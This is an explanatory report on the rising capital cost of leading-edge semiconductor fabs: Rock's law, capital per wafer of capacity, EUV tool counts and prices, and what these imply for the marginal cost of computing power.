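# The Rising Capital Cost of Leading-Edge Chip Capacity and the Marginal Cost of Computing Power

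## What a leading-edge chip factory is and how its capacity and cost are measured

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Only a few companies run fabs at the leading edge, meaning the newest one or two generations of manufacturing technology in volume production. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which makes chips that other firms design. Leading-edge fabs produce the processors that train and run AI systems, as well as those in phones and servers. A new leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars, and the cost has risen with each generation. The computing power on each wafer has also risen, so the cost of a fab can rise while the cost of computing falls.

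### From wafer to chip

Most of the work in a fab consists of repeating the same sequence of steps to build up the circuit in layers. A machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a liquid that reacts to light. In the next step, lithography, a scanner projects the pattern for one layer of the circuit onto the resist. For the finest layers, leading-edge fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres according to IEEE's *Integrated Circuit Manufacture*. A chemical developer dissolves either the exposed or the unexposed resist, and etching transfers the remaining pattern into the film beneath. Liquid etchants etch sideways as well as down, so fabs etch dense circuits with plasma, which cuts almost vertical walls. At some layers the fab also fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, then heats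 the wafer to activate them.

ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an introduction from the Dutch firm that builds the lithography machines, gives roughly this outline. The process is long because the wafer goes through the steps again for every layer, and a leading-edge chip has dozens of layers. The order of the steps varies by product, as TechTarget notes, and inspection recurs throughout. Micron's *Introduction to Fabrication*, a training course from the American memory maker, divides a fab into ten areas. Two of them, metrology and real-time defect analysis, only catch errors and add nothing to the wafer.

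In a fab, wafers return many times to the same groups of machines, rather than moving down an assembly line with one machine for each step. The busiest group limits how many wafers the plant can start. If a new design needs more layers, or layers that take longer to process, the same machines can process fewer wafers.

After the last layer, the manufacturer tests the chips, cuts the wafer apart and puts the working chips into packages. A package connects the chip to a circuit board and, in most AI processors, to stacks of memory beside it. Packaging often happens in a separate plant with its own capital cost, which matters when companies quote one figure for a whole site.

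### Nodes, yield and wafer starts

Manufacturers call each generation of technology a node and name it after a length, such as "3 nm" or "2 nm" (TSMC writes N3 and N2). The length used to match a physical dimension on the chip. According to the OECD, the names lost their meaning below about 14 or 16 nm, as progress came to depend more on new transistor structures and the names more on marketing. It is not possible to calculate from the names how many more transistors fit on a 2 nm wafer than on a 3 nm one.

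Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work well enough to use. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large AI processors. If the yield falls from 80% to 60%, the number of working chips falls from 48 to 36, and the wafer cost per working chip rises by a third.

A fab's capacity is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it can begin processing each month. This measure is convenient, but it ignores how much computing power each wafer carries. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, was planned to cost about $8.6 billion and process 55,000 wafers a month, according to a list of subsidised projects from METI, the Japanese industry ministry. That is as much capacity as a large leading-edge fab has, but Kumamoto's nodes run from 12 to 28 nm, so each of its wafers carries far less computing power than a 2 nm wafer.

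### Building and tools

Most of the capital expenditure on a fab goes to manufacturing tools, and the rest goes to the building and its services. Quartz puts the building at 20% to 30% of the cost of a plant. According to the publication Construction Physics, whose figures Quartz uses, air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water systems make up close to two-thirds of the building's cost, compared with less than 20% for services in a single-family house.

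Buildings can account for a larger share of a fab's cost. In November 2026 TSMC applied for local tax breaks on a possible fab in Brazos County, Texas, for chips at 2 nm or beyond. The application estimates the cost at $22.6 billion, including $14 billion for tools and equipment (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). The other $8.6 billion, or 38%, would go on buildings and real property (黃, 2026, *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵*). This share may be higher partly because the site is empty land, and the first fab on a site often pays for works that later ones share.

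A company can build a factory's shell and delay buying the tools until it has customers, and it can later refit an old shell for a new node. Most of the Texas tool budget falls in 2030, a year before production would begin.

### Five costs that are easy to confuse

When people say that chips are getting more expensive to make, they may mean any of five quantities, which do not always move together.

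| Quantity | How to calculate it | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per fab | Capital expenditure on one plant | Whether a company can afford to build at the leading edge at all, and how large a subsidy would change its mind |
| Capital intensity of capacity | Capital expenditure divided by the wafers a year that it makes possible | How much to invest for a given increase in output |
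| Cost per wafer | A year's capital and running costs divided by the wafers processed | What a foundry has to charge |
| Cost per transistor | Cost per wafer divided by the transistors on its working chips | Whether a chip designer should move a product to a newer node |
| Cost per unit of computing power | Cost of a processor, or of a complete system, divided by the calculations it can do per second | How much computing to buy |

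Rock's law is the observation that the cost of a new leading-edge fab doubles about every four years. Cost per fab is a poor guide to the other cost measures because fabs have no standard size. The cleanrooms in TSMC's advanced fabs have about twice the area of those in an industry-standard logic fab, according to GPEC, the Phoenix area's economic development body. A single fab number can also cover several plants. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, from Tom's Hardware, lists four phases for Fab 22 in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, and each phase starts production on its own schedule. If companies built larger fabs, the cost per fab would rise even if the cost per wafer of capacity stayed the same.

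Capital intensity and cost per wafer are easy to confuse because both are expressed in dollars per wafer and are similar in size. *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimates a cost of around $28 billion for a 2 nm fab with about 50,000 wafer starts a month, and expects a price of $30,000 for each 2 nm wafer. Dividing $28 billion by 600,000 wafers a year gives a capital intensity of about $46,700. That amount buys the capacity to process one wafer a year for the life of the plant, while the customer pays $30,000 for every wafer, so the $16,700 difference is not a loss on each wafer. Converting the investment into a charge per wafer requires the user cost of capital, which is the yearly cost of holding and using an asset.

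Running a fab adds further costs. For its benchmark 28 nm fab, which starts 400,000 wafers a year, McKinsey finds that utilities account for 10% to 15% of the levelized cost (all spending spread over the plant's lifetime output) and construction for another 10% to 15%. A leading-edge fab will have the same kinds of cost, but in different proportions. The $30,000 is a price, so it also has to cover the foundry's profit, which is not part of the resource cost (the value of the labour, materials and capital used up).

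Computing power depends on the number of transistors, but also on how designers arrange them, how precise the calculations have to be and how fast memory can supply data. Suppose, purely for illustration, that from one node to the next the capital needed per wafer of yearly capacity rises by 40%, while the computing power of the working chips on each wafer doubles. Capital per unit of computing power then falls by 30%, because 1.4 divided by 2 is 0.7. Fabs can therefore become more expensive while computing gets cheaper.

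An economic model of growth with AI needs the marginal cost of computing power, which is the cost of adding one more unit. Such a model treats computing as something an economy can accumulate, like machines or buildings. Firms keep buying until the next unit would earn no more than it costs, so the marginal cost governs how far and how fast the stock grows. The average cost over existing plants can mislead because those plants were built at older prices and at a pace suppliers could manage, whereas a rush to double capacity would bid up the price of tools, cleanroom builders and trained engineers. A modeller who used only the rising price of fabs would wrongly have computing become more expensive with every generation. One who extended the past fall in the price of computing would wrongly assume that the economy can have any amount of it at the trend price. Avoiding both errors requires working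 out how much capital a wafer needs, how much computing it provides and what it costs to add wafers quickly.

### An illustrative fab

The later arithmetic uses round numbers for an example fab that costs $24 billion and can start 50,000 wafers a month. That is 600,000 wafers a year, or $40,000 of capital for each wafer of annual capacity.

The $24 billion is an assumption, the midpoint between the IBS estimates of about $20 billion for a 3 nm fab of this size and $28 billion for a 2 nm one. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* gives $28 to $30 billion for the same capacity at N2 and its successor A16, though this estimate is pieced together from incomplete data. If the building accounts for 20% to 30% of the cost, the tools in the illustrative fab cost about $17 to $19 billion. The industry association SEMI projects that plants worldwide for 300-millimetre wafers, the modern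 standard, will spend $133 billion on equipment in 2026, so the cost of equipping this one fab would equal between an eighth and a seventh of that total. Its output would also be large compared with TSMC's entire 2 nm capacity, which is rising to 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026).

Companies rarely publish cost and capacity together, but TSMC (2022) did so for its site in Phoenix, Arizona. Two fabs were to cost approximately $40 billion and make over 600,000 wafers a year, about the same as the illustrative fab. Their capital intensity is therefore at most $66,700 per wafer of annual capacity, compared with $40,000 for the illustrative fab.

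Location probably explains some of the difference. McKinsey credits Taiwan's fabs with efficient execution and nearby suppliers, and a first plant in Arizona could not count on either. Scale may also contribute, because TSMC was paying for two medium-sized fabs rather than one large one. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, divides the Arizona capacity into 20,000 wafers a month at N5 and 30,000 at N3. The mix of nodes, however, lowers the average, since N5 capacity is cheaper, so the N3 part must have cost more than the $66,700 average.

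The illustrative fab is therefore best treated as an efficient plant at full scale, and $40,000 is on the low side for new capacity outside Taiwan. Using the Arizona figure instead would multiply the capital costs derived from the example by 1.67.

### Reading announced totals

The Arizona plan has since grown well beyond $40 billion. TSMC now puts it at $265 billion, up from $12 billion in 2020, and plans to build packaging plants and a research centre there as well as fabs. The latest $100 billion is for four more fabs, and the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* lists 12 facilities in all. The average of about $22 billion per facility is an unreliable estimate of the price of a fab, because it combines different kinds of plant and adds up spending from many years without adjusting for changes in the dollar's value.

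Smaller announcements also combine several facilities or phases in one figure. In 2026, Taiwan's government approved a $20 billion capital injection for TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, which covers both a fab and a packaging plant (Han, 2026, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*). Documents for a site in Sherman, Texas, propose $45 billion for two fabs without naming the manufacturer. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman*, suggests it could be TSMC. SpaceX's application for its "Terafab" in Texas lists $55 billion for the initial phases and $119 billion for the whole project, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX files for $55 billion semiconductor fab in rural Texas*. The plan combines chipmaking with "advanced computing fabrication".

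The Brazos County application is a better source than most because it concerns a single fab and separates tools from buildings, but it includes a shop for making lithography masks, which not every fab has. TSMC has made no final decision, and 黃 reports that it is also considering more land in Arizona. A company choosing between two states has some reason to make its planned investment look large. Even a well-itemised cost can't be used to calculate capital intensity without a figure for wafer capacity.

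That capacity has to belong to the same plan as the cost. METI's list has TSMC's second Kumamoto fab at about $13.9 billion for 63,000 wafers a month on nodes from 6 to 40 nm, or $18,400 per yearly wafer. Taiwan's government authorised an investment of $5.26 billion for the plant in 2024, well under half of METI's figure, according to Tseng, writing for the news service Focus Taiwan. In 2026 TSMC switched the plant to 3 nm. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Upgrade Kumamoto 2nd Plant to 3nm* (2026) cites a Yomiuri Shimbun report that the investment would now reach $17 billion, and Tseng gives a capacity of 15,000 wafers a month, which implies about $94,000 per yearly wafer. But the first phase that Japan approved for subsidy in October 2026 is for only 6,000 a month, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026), and dividing the $17 billion by that capacity gives $236,000. The higher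 figure is almost certainly wrong, because the $17 billion presumably pays for more than the first phase. The $94,000 could be about right for a small 3 nm line in a new building, but it deserves much less weight than the Arizona figure because its cost and capacity come from separate reports, made months apart while the plant was being replanned.

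## Rock's law and the rising cost of a single fab

Rock's law is named after Arthur Rock, an American investor who helped set up Intel in 1968 and sat on its board from the beginning. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited Rock with spotting the four-year doubling in fab costs, according to Conversable Economist's *semiconductors moores law and rocks law* (2025). Moore's own, better-known law is that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore also wrote and spoke about the cost of fabs, and some writers call Rock's observation Moore's second law.

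A cost that doubles every four years grows 18.9% a year. At that rate, it rises 5.7-fold in a decade and 32-fold in two decades.

### Several versions of the law

The early statements are vaguer. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, called the rising cost of lithography tools "another exponential" and charted the cost of a plant over several generations, but gave no doubling time and did not mention Rock. Moore (1996), in *Nanometers and Gigabucks*, used the name "Rock's Law", but for exponential growth in the cost of processing a single wafer. This wording may be an error in the computer-generated transcript, because the surrounding passage is about the price of whole plants. Ross (2003), in *5 Commandments*, applies the four-year doubling to the cost of semiconductor tools.

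The choice between these versions matters, because the cost of a fab can rise just because fabs get bigger, with tool prices unchanged.

Writers also confuse equipment prices with the cost of a fab. IET's *the price of independence* gives the cost of fitting out a fab as $12,000 in the late 1960s and $12 million in the late 1990s, but in Moore's 1995 paper those are the prices of a single piece of equipment. The figures don't fit a four-year doubling either, since a thousandfold rise in about 29 years means doubling every 2.9 years.

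### Fab costs from the 1960s to 2026

Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of Moore's Law*, puts the cost of a new fab at $14 million in 1966 and $1.5 billion in 1995, both in 1995 dollars. The other early figures are not adjusted for inflation unless noted. According to Moore, Intel spent $3 million in 1968 on its first factory and the development of its first products and processes. An essay on SemiWiki puts the cost of a fab at about $4 million around 1970, equivalent to $31 million in 2024. *The Fab visualizations* gives an estimate of around $200 million for 1980, but it is an unsigned web history and deserves less weight than Moore's first-hand figures.

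Moore's cost figures from the 1990s are especially useful because they specify the fab's capacity. In January 1996 he put the cost of a factory for 5,000 wafers a week at about $1.5 billion, including $300 million to $500 million for the building. In *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (1997) put the cost of a next-generation fab for 10,000 wafers a week at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and said that Intel would typically build a fab of that size.

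Recent projects have better-documented costs, but their capacity is often not stated. The 2024 SemiWiki essay lists projected costs of $15 billion for each of two Intel fabs in Arizona and $25 billion for Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas.

| Year | Fab | Cost | Wafers a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | New fab | $14 million (1995 dollars) | Not given | Schaller |
| 1968 | Intel's first | $3 million, including product development | Not given | Moore |
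| About 1970 | Typical fab | $4 million | Not given | SemiWiki |
| 1980 | New fab | $200 million | Not given | *The Fab visualizations* |
| 1996 | 0.35 micron | $1.5 billion | 260,000 (200 mm) | Moore |
| 1997 | 0.25 micron | $2–2.5 billion | 520,000 (200 mm) | Moore |
| 2022 | TSMC Arizona, average of two | $20 billion | 300,000 (300 mm) | TSMC |
| 2024 | Intel Arizona, each of two | $15 billion | Not given | SemiWiki |
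| 2024 | Samsung Taylor | $25 billion | Not given | SemiWiki |
| 2025 | Model 2 nm fab | $28 billion | 600,000 (300 mm) | IBS |
| 2026 | Possible TSMC fab in Brazos County | $22.6 billion | Not given | Downing |

All costs except the first are in nominal dollars, so they include general inflation. The IBS estimate is listed under 2025, the year 2 nm chips entered volume production. The later rows come from plans, consultants' estimates and a tax application, so differences of a few billion dollars between them mean little.

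### Testing the doubling time

The nominal cost of a leading-edge fab rose from $3 million in 1968 to $28 billion in 2025, doubling every 4.3 years on average, close to the four-year doubling in Rock's law. Growth slowed sharply during that period. The cost rose 500-fold between 1968 and 1996, doubling every 3.1 years, but less than 19-fold from 1996 to 2025, doubling every 6.9 years, or 10.6% annual growth. Had the cost doubled every four years from 1996, a leading-edge fab would have cost about $228 billion in 2025.

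The slowdown also appears with end points other than the IBS figure. Measured from the same 1996 plant, the doubling time is 7.0 years using TSMC's Arizona average, 6.9 using Samsung's Taylor fab, 7.7 using the Brazos County plan and 8.4 using Intel's Arizona fabs.

Adjusting for inflation lengthens the doubling times but leaves the same pattern. Schaller's constant-dollar figures imply a doubling every 4.3 years up to 1995, which is close to Rock's law. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so $28 billion today is worth about $14 billion in mid-1990s dollars. The real cost of a fab has therefore doubled only about every nine years since 1995. Schaller calculated that, if the trend continued, a single fab would cost more than $10 billion in 1995 dollars by 2005. TSMC's Arizona fabs reached roughly that level only in 2022.

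There are few figures for the years in between. *Two slopes, running in opposite economic directions*, an unsigned chart, shows the nominal cost rising from $2.0 billion in 2002 to $28 billion in 2025, doubling about every six years. If the 2002 figure is right, the cost of a fab hardly changed for several years after Moore's 1997 talk and then grew faster, though still more slowly than Rock's law predicts.

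A nominal growth rate of 10% to 12% a year fits the cost of a fab over the past three decades better than 18.9% does, so an economic model should not assume the higher rate. The lower rate is still for a whole fab, and part of the growth may come from fabs having become larger.

### Separating size from capital intensity

The cost of a fab is the product of its size and its capital intensity:

cost per fab = yearly wafers × capital per yearly wafer

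Suppose the cost of a fab grows at Rock's 18.9% a year while the number of wafers it can process a year grows at 8%. Capital per yearly wafer is the first divided by the second, so it grows by a factor of 1.189 ÷ 1.08 = 1.101, or about 10% a year. At that rate it doubles in a little over seven years, while the cost of a fab doubles in four. Using Rock's law to project the cost of capacity would therefore overestimate it by a factor of about 2.2 after ten years.

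The 8% is an assumption, and Moore's figures allow a rough check. The 1996 plant cost about $5,800 per wafer of yearly capacity and the 1997 plant about $4,300, taking the middle of Moore's range. The IBS fab costs $46,700 per wafer of yearly capacity. Intel's wafers were 200 mm across in the 1990s, and today's 300 mm wafers have 2.25 times the area. The table shows the yearly growth in each quantity up to 2025, first by wafer count and then by silicon area.

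| Annual growth to 2025, nominal dollars | From the 1996 plant | From the 1997 plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per fab | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| Wafers per fab | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Capital per yearly wafer | 7.5% | 8.9% |
| Silicon area per fab | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Capital per unit of yearly area | 4.5% | 5.8% |

If fab capacity is measured in wafers, most of the growth in fab costs came from capital intensity, and fab size grew far more slowly than the 8% in the example. Size and capital intensity both contributed substantially if capacity is measured in silicon area. After inflation, capital per unit of area rose by only 2% to 3% a year. Area is the better measure for comparisons across the change in wafer size, because a larger wafer holds more chips. Today's leading-edge fabs all use 300 mm wafers, so the two measures are equivalent for comparisons among them.

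These rates are approximate, mainly because the starting points are uncertain. In 1995 Moore expected plants of the 0.25-micron generation to cost more than $2 billion, apparently for 5,000 wafers a week, but the 1997 talk gave only $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion for that capacity, a figure that may leave out the building. Using TSMC's Arizona fabs as the end point would attribute even more of the growth to capital intensity, because they average 300,000 wafers a year, fewer than Intel's typical fab of 1997.

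A comparison at fixed capacity avoids some of these problems. The IBS estimates for 3 nm and 2 nm are for fabs of the same size, so the 40% increase, from $20 billion to $28 billion, is entirely a rise in capital intensity. If three years separate the two nodes, the rise is 12% a year, faster than the average since the 1990s. This is one consultancy's estimate for one change of node, but it suggests that the capital needed per wafer of capacity will not level off soon.

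Moore's estimates also show how larger wafers can offset a rise in fab cost. In 1997 he expected the next generation of technology, combined with 300 mm wafers, to raise the capital cost of capacity for 5,000 wafers a week from about $1.25 billion to $2 billion. That cost would rise by 60% while wafer area rose by 125%, so the capital cost per unit of area would fall by 29%. The industry has not moved to a larger wafer since, so chipmakers have not had another saving of this kind.

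### Why small fabs are inefficient

Manufacturing tools come in whole units, so a fab that needs only a third of a scanner's capacity wastes the rest. Moore chose 5,000 wafers a week for the cost comparisons because a plant of about that size could keep its equipment busy. At that size, the builder could match the output of different types of machine by installing "two of these and seven of those".

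Lithography illustrates how larger fabs save money per wafer. According to IET, a scanner prints one layer on one wafer about every 30 seconds and costs around $200 million. Running nonstop, it could print about 86,400 layers a month. If each wafer needs 20 passes through this type of scanner, one machine can handle 4,320 wafers a month. A fab starting 5,000 wafers a month would then need two scanners, which would sit idle 42% of the time and cost about $6,700 per wafer of yearly capacity. A fab starting 20,000 wafers a month would need five scanners, at about $4,200 per wafer, and one starting 50,000 would need twelve, at $4,000.

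Most of the saving in this example comes before 20,000 wafers a month, which is close to Moore's 5,000 a week. The minimum efficient scale, the size at which unit costs stop falling noticeably, is higher for a real fab than for scanners alone because many types of tool have to be in balance at once. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab has 1,200 manufacturing tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. A larger plant can also keep working when one machine of a type breaks down, and it spreads the cost of water treatment, air handling and engineering staff over more wafers. By 1997 Moore was describing a plant for 5,000 wafers a week as very small.

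A badly balanced production line becomes more costly as tools get more expensive. Leaving a machine idle wasted little money when it cost $12,000, but wastes a lot when it costs $200 million. Companies therefore have a reason to build bigger fabs as tool prices rise, which means that fab size and capital intensity are partly linked. Companies can still build below the minimum efficient scale. TSMC's second Kumamoto fab, which Japan is subsidizing, will be well below the usual size.

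Some costs depend more on the size of the company than on the size of the fab. Moore said in 1996 that engineering a new production process cost several hundred million dollars per generation, before any spending on copying it into more factories. A company with five fabs can spread that cost over five times as many wafers as a company with one.

### How many firms can afford the leading edge

Large fabs and high development costs together limit how many companies the market can support. Even TSMC's planned 2 nm capacity equals only two of the illustrative fabs. A rival with a fifth of that volume would fill less than half of one fab and would have to recover its development costs from a fifth as many wafers.

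Companies were already sharing the cost of building fabs in the 1990s. Schaller reports that IBM was building a plant with Toshiba, and Motorola with Siemens. A $10 billion fab would have cost about 80% of Intel's net worth at the time. By 2020, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still made leading-edge logic chips, such as processors, according to *Two slopes*.

A wealthy newcomer can buy the building and the tools, but may still need one of these companies to provide a working production process and people who know how to run it. TSMC is in talks with the backers of SpaceX's Terafab. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that C. C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, was open to different forms of cooperation but insisted that TSMC run the fab.

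With so few suppliers, the number of new fabs depends on a handful of investment decisions. The price of a wafer may also stay well above its resource cost, because customers have few other suppliers to choose from.

### The prediction that costs would end Moore's law

People in the industry have long expected cost to limit miniaturisation before physics did. In 1977 Robert Noyce, then chairman of Intel, wrote that economics was more likely than physics to be the limit. In the mid-1990s the analyst Dan Hutcheson predicted that the price of a transistor would stop falling between 2003 and 2005, leaving no economic reason to make transistors smaller. Byte's *limits of computing* (1997) reported that a growing number of commentators expected the cost of new fabs to flatten Moore's curve.

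In 1995 Moore argued that finance would eventually determine the pace of technical progress, because capital costs were rising far faster than the industry's revenue and chipmakers had little room left to compensate by improving yields or keeping tools busier. Revenue also could not keep growing at its old pace for long. Chips amounted to about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and on the existing trend they would have reached 1% by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025. Moore thought a share much above 1% would be surprising.

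The argument depends heavily on how fast revenue grows. In 1995 the industry earned about $150 billion, so a $1.5 billion fab cost 1% of that. If fab costs grew 18.9% a year and revenue grew 15%, the rate Moore took as the trend, that share would double in about two decades, which the industry could probably have managed. If revenue growth slowed to 5%, the share would double in five and a half years, and before long no company could justify a new fab.

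Part of the prediction failed because fab costs stopped growing at 18.9% a year. Revenue had also grown enough to pay for earlier increases. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) reports that US chip manufacturing rose from about 0.09% of GDP in 1965 to almost 1% in 2000. A more expensive fab can also make cheaper transistors if it makes enough of them, and Chip History's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) argued that this had happened so far. Hutcheson came to mock the idea of an approaching limit. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, he compared it to a conspiracy theory that nobody can disprove to its believers.

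The foundry model also helped pay for new fabs. A chip designer that needs 100,000 wafers a year can't fill a fab built for 600,000, but six such designers can fill it by sharing a foundry. None of them has to pay for the plant, and when one product sells badly, the foundry can give its capacity to another. A foundry can draw on the revenue of much of the industry, whereas the forecasts of the 1990s tended to compare the price of a fab with the finances of a single chipmaker such as Intel.

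TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion and its net profit margin was 51.1%, according to 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026). Its profit for the quarter was therefore about $24 billion, the price of the illustrative fab. Capital expenditure was $13.8 billion, or 30% of revenue. Conversable Economist gives 30% to 50% as TSMC's usual range, so its record spending on fabs is not an unusually large share of revenue.

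TSMC plans capital expenditure of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026. In October it kept that budget unchanged even as it raised its forecast for the year's sales growth to 44% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Moore estimated that the entire industry invested $35 billion in 1995. TSMC alone is now spending nearly as much after inflation.

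The budget would pay for about two and a half of the illustrative fabs, but not all of it goes to leading-edge fabs. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide, 张 reports, and its plans for the next few years include 13 plants in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging, and five or six abroad. Analysts expect capital expenditure to rise again in 2027, with an average forecast of $75 billion. Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, but TSMC says it is too early to give a figure.

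By Moore's simple test, such spending makes sense if each dollar of capital expenditure in a year adds about a dollar to yearly revenue. TSMC's third-quarter revenue rose 41.2% from a year earlier, or about $13.6 billion, which almost exactly equaled the quarter's capital expenditure. The match is partly luck, because new fabs take years to earn anything and some of the extra revenue probably came from higher prices. Still, TSMC is not in the position Moore feared, in which costs outgrow revenue.

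Fabs also earn money for longer than people in the 1990s expected. Schaller wrote that state-of-the-art fabs became obsolete in three to five years. TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in 2018 and at 5 nm in 2020, and in the third quarter of 2026 those two nodes still brought in 38% of its wafer revenue, compared with 8% from 2 nm. A fab that is no longer at the leading edge can therefore help pay for its successor, and writing off the whole investment within five years would overstate the annual capital cost.

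Pooling demand protects a foundry less when its customers all depend on the same market. High-performance computing, which includes AI processors, accounted for 68% of TSMC's revenue in the quarter, and smartphones for 21%. If spending on AI fell, many of the customers that share TSMC's newest fabs would cut their orders at the same time, but the company would still bear the cost of the plants it had already built.

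## Why a unit of wafer capacity costs more with each generation

A new node usually needs more capital per wafer, even in a fab of the same size. Either each wafer needs more machine time, or an hour of machine time costs more. A short formula for the number of machines a fab needs can separate these two causes.

### Counting the machines

A pass is one trip of a wafer through a given type of machine. To find how many machines a fab needs, divide the passes its wafers require each month by the passes one machine can supply:

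machines = (wafers per month × passes per wafer) ÷ (wafers per hour × hours per month × share of time running)

The number of machines of each type is the result rounded up to a whole number. That number times the price per machine is the cost of that type, and the sum over all types is the cost of the fab's tools. The capital intensity is the total cost of the tools and the building divided by the number of wafers per year.

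If each of the illustrative fab's 50,000 wafers a month needs 20 passes through an EUV machine, the fab needs a million passes a month. A machine that handles 160 wafers an hour and runs for 80% of a 720-hour month can make 92,160 passes, so the fab needs 11 machines. At $220 million each, they cost $2.42 billion, or about $4,000 per wafer of yearly capacity. That is about a tenth of the fab's capital intensity of $40,000.

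If the effective throughput halves, the fab needs 22 machines, which cost $4.84 billion. Capital intensity rises by another $4,000 even though each machine costs the same. Doubling the passes to 40 would have the same effect.

Apart from rounding, the size of the fab makes no difference, because twice as many wafers need twice as many machines. The capital per yearly wafer for one type of machine is:

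passes × price ÷ (wafers per hour × running hours per year)

A machine that costs 40% more and works 40% faster leaves capital intensity unchanged. Capital intensity rises if wafers need more passes through the machine, or if machine prices rise faster than throughput.

Industry models use the same method with more detail. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Fab Model* also includes a rework rate, the share of wafers that have to repeat a step. If the example fab had to rework 3% of its wafers, it would need a twelfth machine.

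### Comparing the example with real machines

ASML rates the speed of its EUV machines at a given dose, the light energy that reaches each square centimetre of the resist. Finer patterns often need a higher dose, which slows the machine down. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C*, that model handles at least 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 millijoules, but is guaranteed to handle only 135 at a second dose setting. A new node can therefore need more machines even if the number of passes stays the same.

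The table compares successive models at a dose of 30 millijoules, except for the planned model, whose dose is not specified. The last column applies the formula with 20 passes and 80% running time.

| EUV machine | Main logic nodes | Wafers per hour | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400C | 7 and 5 nm | About 135 | 13 |
| NXE:3600D | 5 and 3 nm | 160 | 11 |
| NXE:3800E | 2 nm | 220 | 8 |
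| Planned for 2030 or later | Not given | Up to 330 | 6 |

The rates for the NXE:3600D and NXE:3800E come from van Gerven in Bits & Chips. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* lists the machine's productivity as 15% to 20% higher than the NXE:3400C's, which implies about 135 wafers an hour for the older machine. The last row uses a forecast from 3DTested's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*.

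The example's 160 wafers an hour is therefore the previous model's speed, and a new 2 nm fab could do the same work with three fewer machines. The newest model is faster because it has a stronger light source and quicker wafer stages, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*.

The assumption of 80% running time is plausible, though the evidence is old. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* gives ASML's 2019 average as about 75%, and 85% for customers who put off upgrades. The example fab would need 12 machines at 75% and still need 11 at 85%. A machine that is ready to work can also sit idle waiting for wafers.

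The number of passes is less certain because chipmakers rarely publish it. According to *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, the 5 nm node uses up to 14 EUV layers, which would require eight of the example's machines. Twenty passes is a reasonable guess for a later node.

ASML's accounts give a rough check on the price of an EUV machine. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports EUV revenue of €11.6 billion in 2025 from 48 machines. Four were new high-numerical-aperture (High-NA) machines, which heise online's *Lithography systems* prices at about €350 million each. The other 44 therefore brought in about €10.2 billion, an average of €232 million each.

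The same calculation for 2024, using *Financial performance* from ASML's 2025 annual report, gives an average price of about €181 million for an ordinary EUV machine. That year's revenue came from 42 machines and was €2.6 billion lower than in 2025. The average price rose 28% from 2024 to 2025, mainly because customers moved to the NXE:3800E. heise's range of €170 million to €200 million fits the 2024 average better than the 2025 one.

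The $220 million in the example is therefore about right for the older model. The 2025 average is about $265 million at mid-2026 exchange rates. Eight machines at that price cost $2.12 billion, 12% less than the 11 machines in the example. So the newest machine is more expensive but does not raise the cost of a given number of passes.

The example leaves out the deep ultraviolet machines that print the less demanding layers. *Wafer Fab Equipment Trends at 2nm* (Rao, 2025) puts all lithography at nearly half of equipment costs at 2 nm, which would be $8 billion to $9 billion in the illustrative fab. That estimate looks high, because ASML expects 2026 sales of about $50 billion, including services, which is less than 40% of the $133 billion that SEMI projects for equipment in 300-millimetre fabs. But leading-edge logic uses more EUV than most other chips, so its lithography share could be above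 the average.

### How new processes change the number of steps

Deep ultraviolet machines can't print lines closer together than roughly 80 nanometres in a single exposure. Chipmakers got round this limit with multiple patterning, which splits a dense layer into two or more coarser patterns and prints them one after another. Each extra exposure needs its own coating and developing, and often its own deposition, etching and inspection. The fab therefore needs more machines to process the same number of wafers, even if each machine costs no more than before.

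EUV can print many of these layers in one exposure. An EUV machine costs much more than a deep ultraviolet one, so it saves capital only if it replaces enough exposures. Suppose a deep ultraviolet machine costs $75 million and prints 250 wafers an hour, which is $300,000 for each wafer an hour, and every exposure needs another $300,000 of supporting tools. The EUV machine in the example costs about $1.4 million for each wafer an hour.

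| Way of printing one layer | Lithography, $ million | Other tools, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
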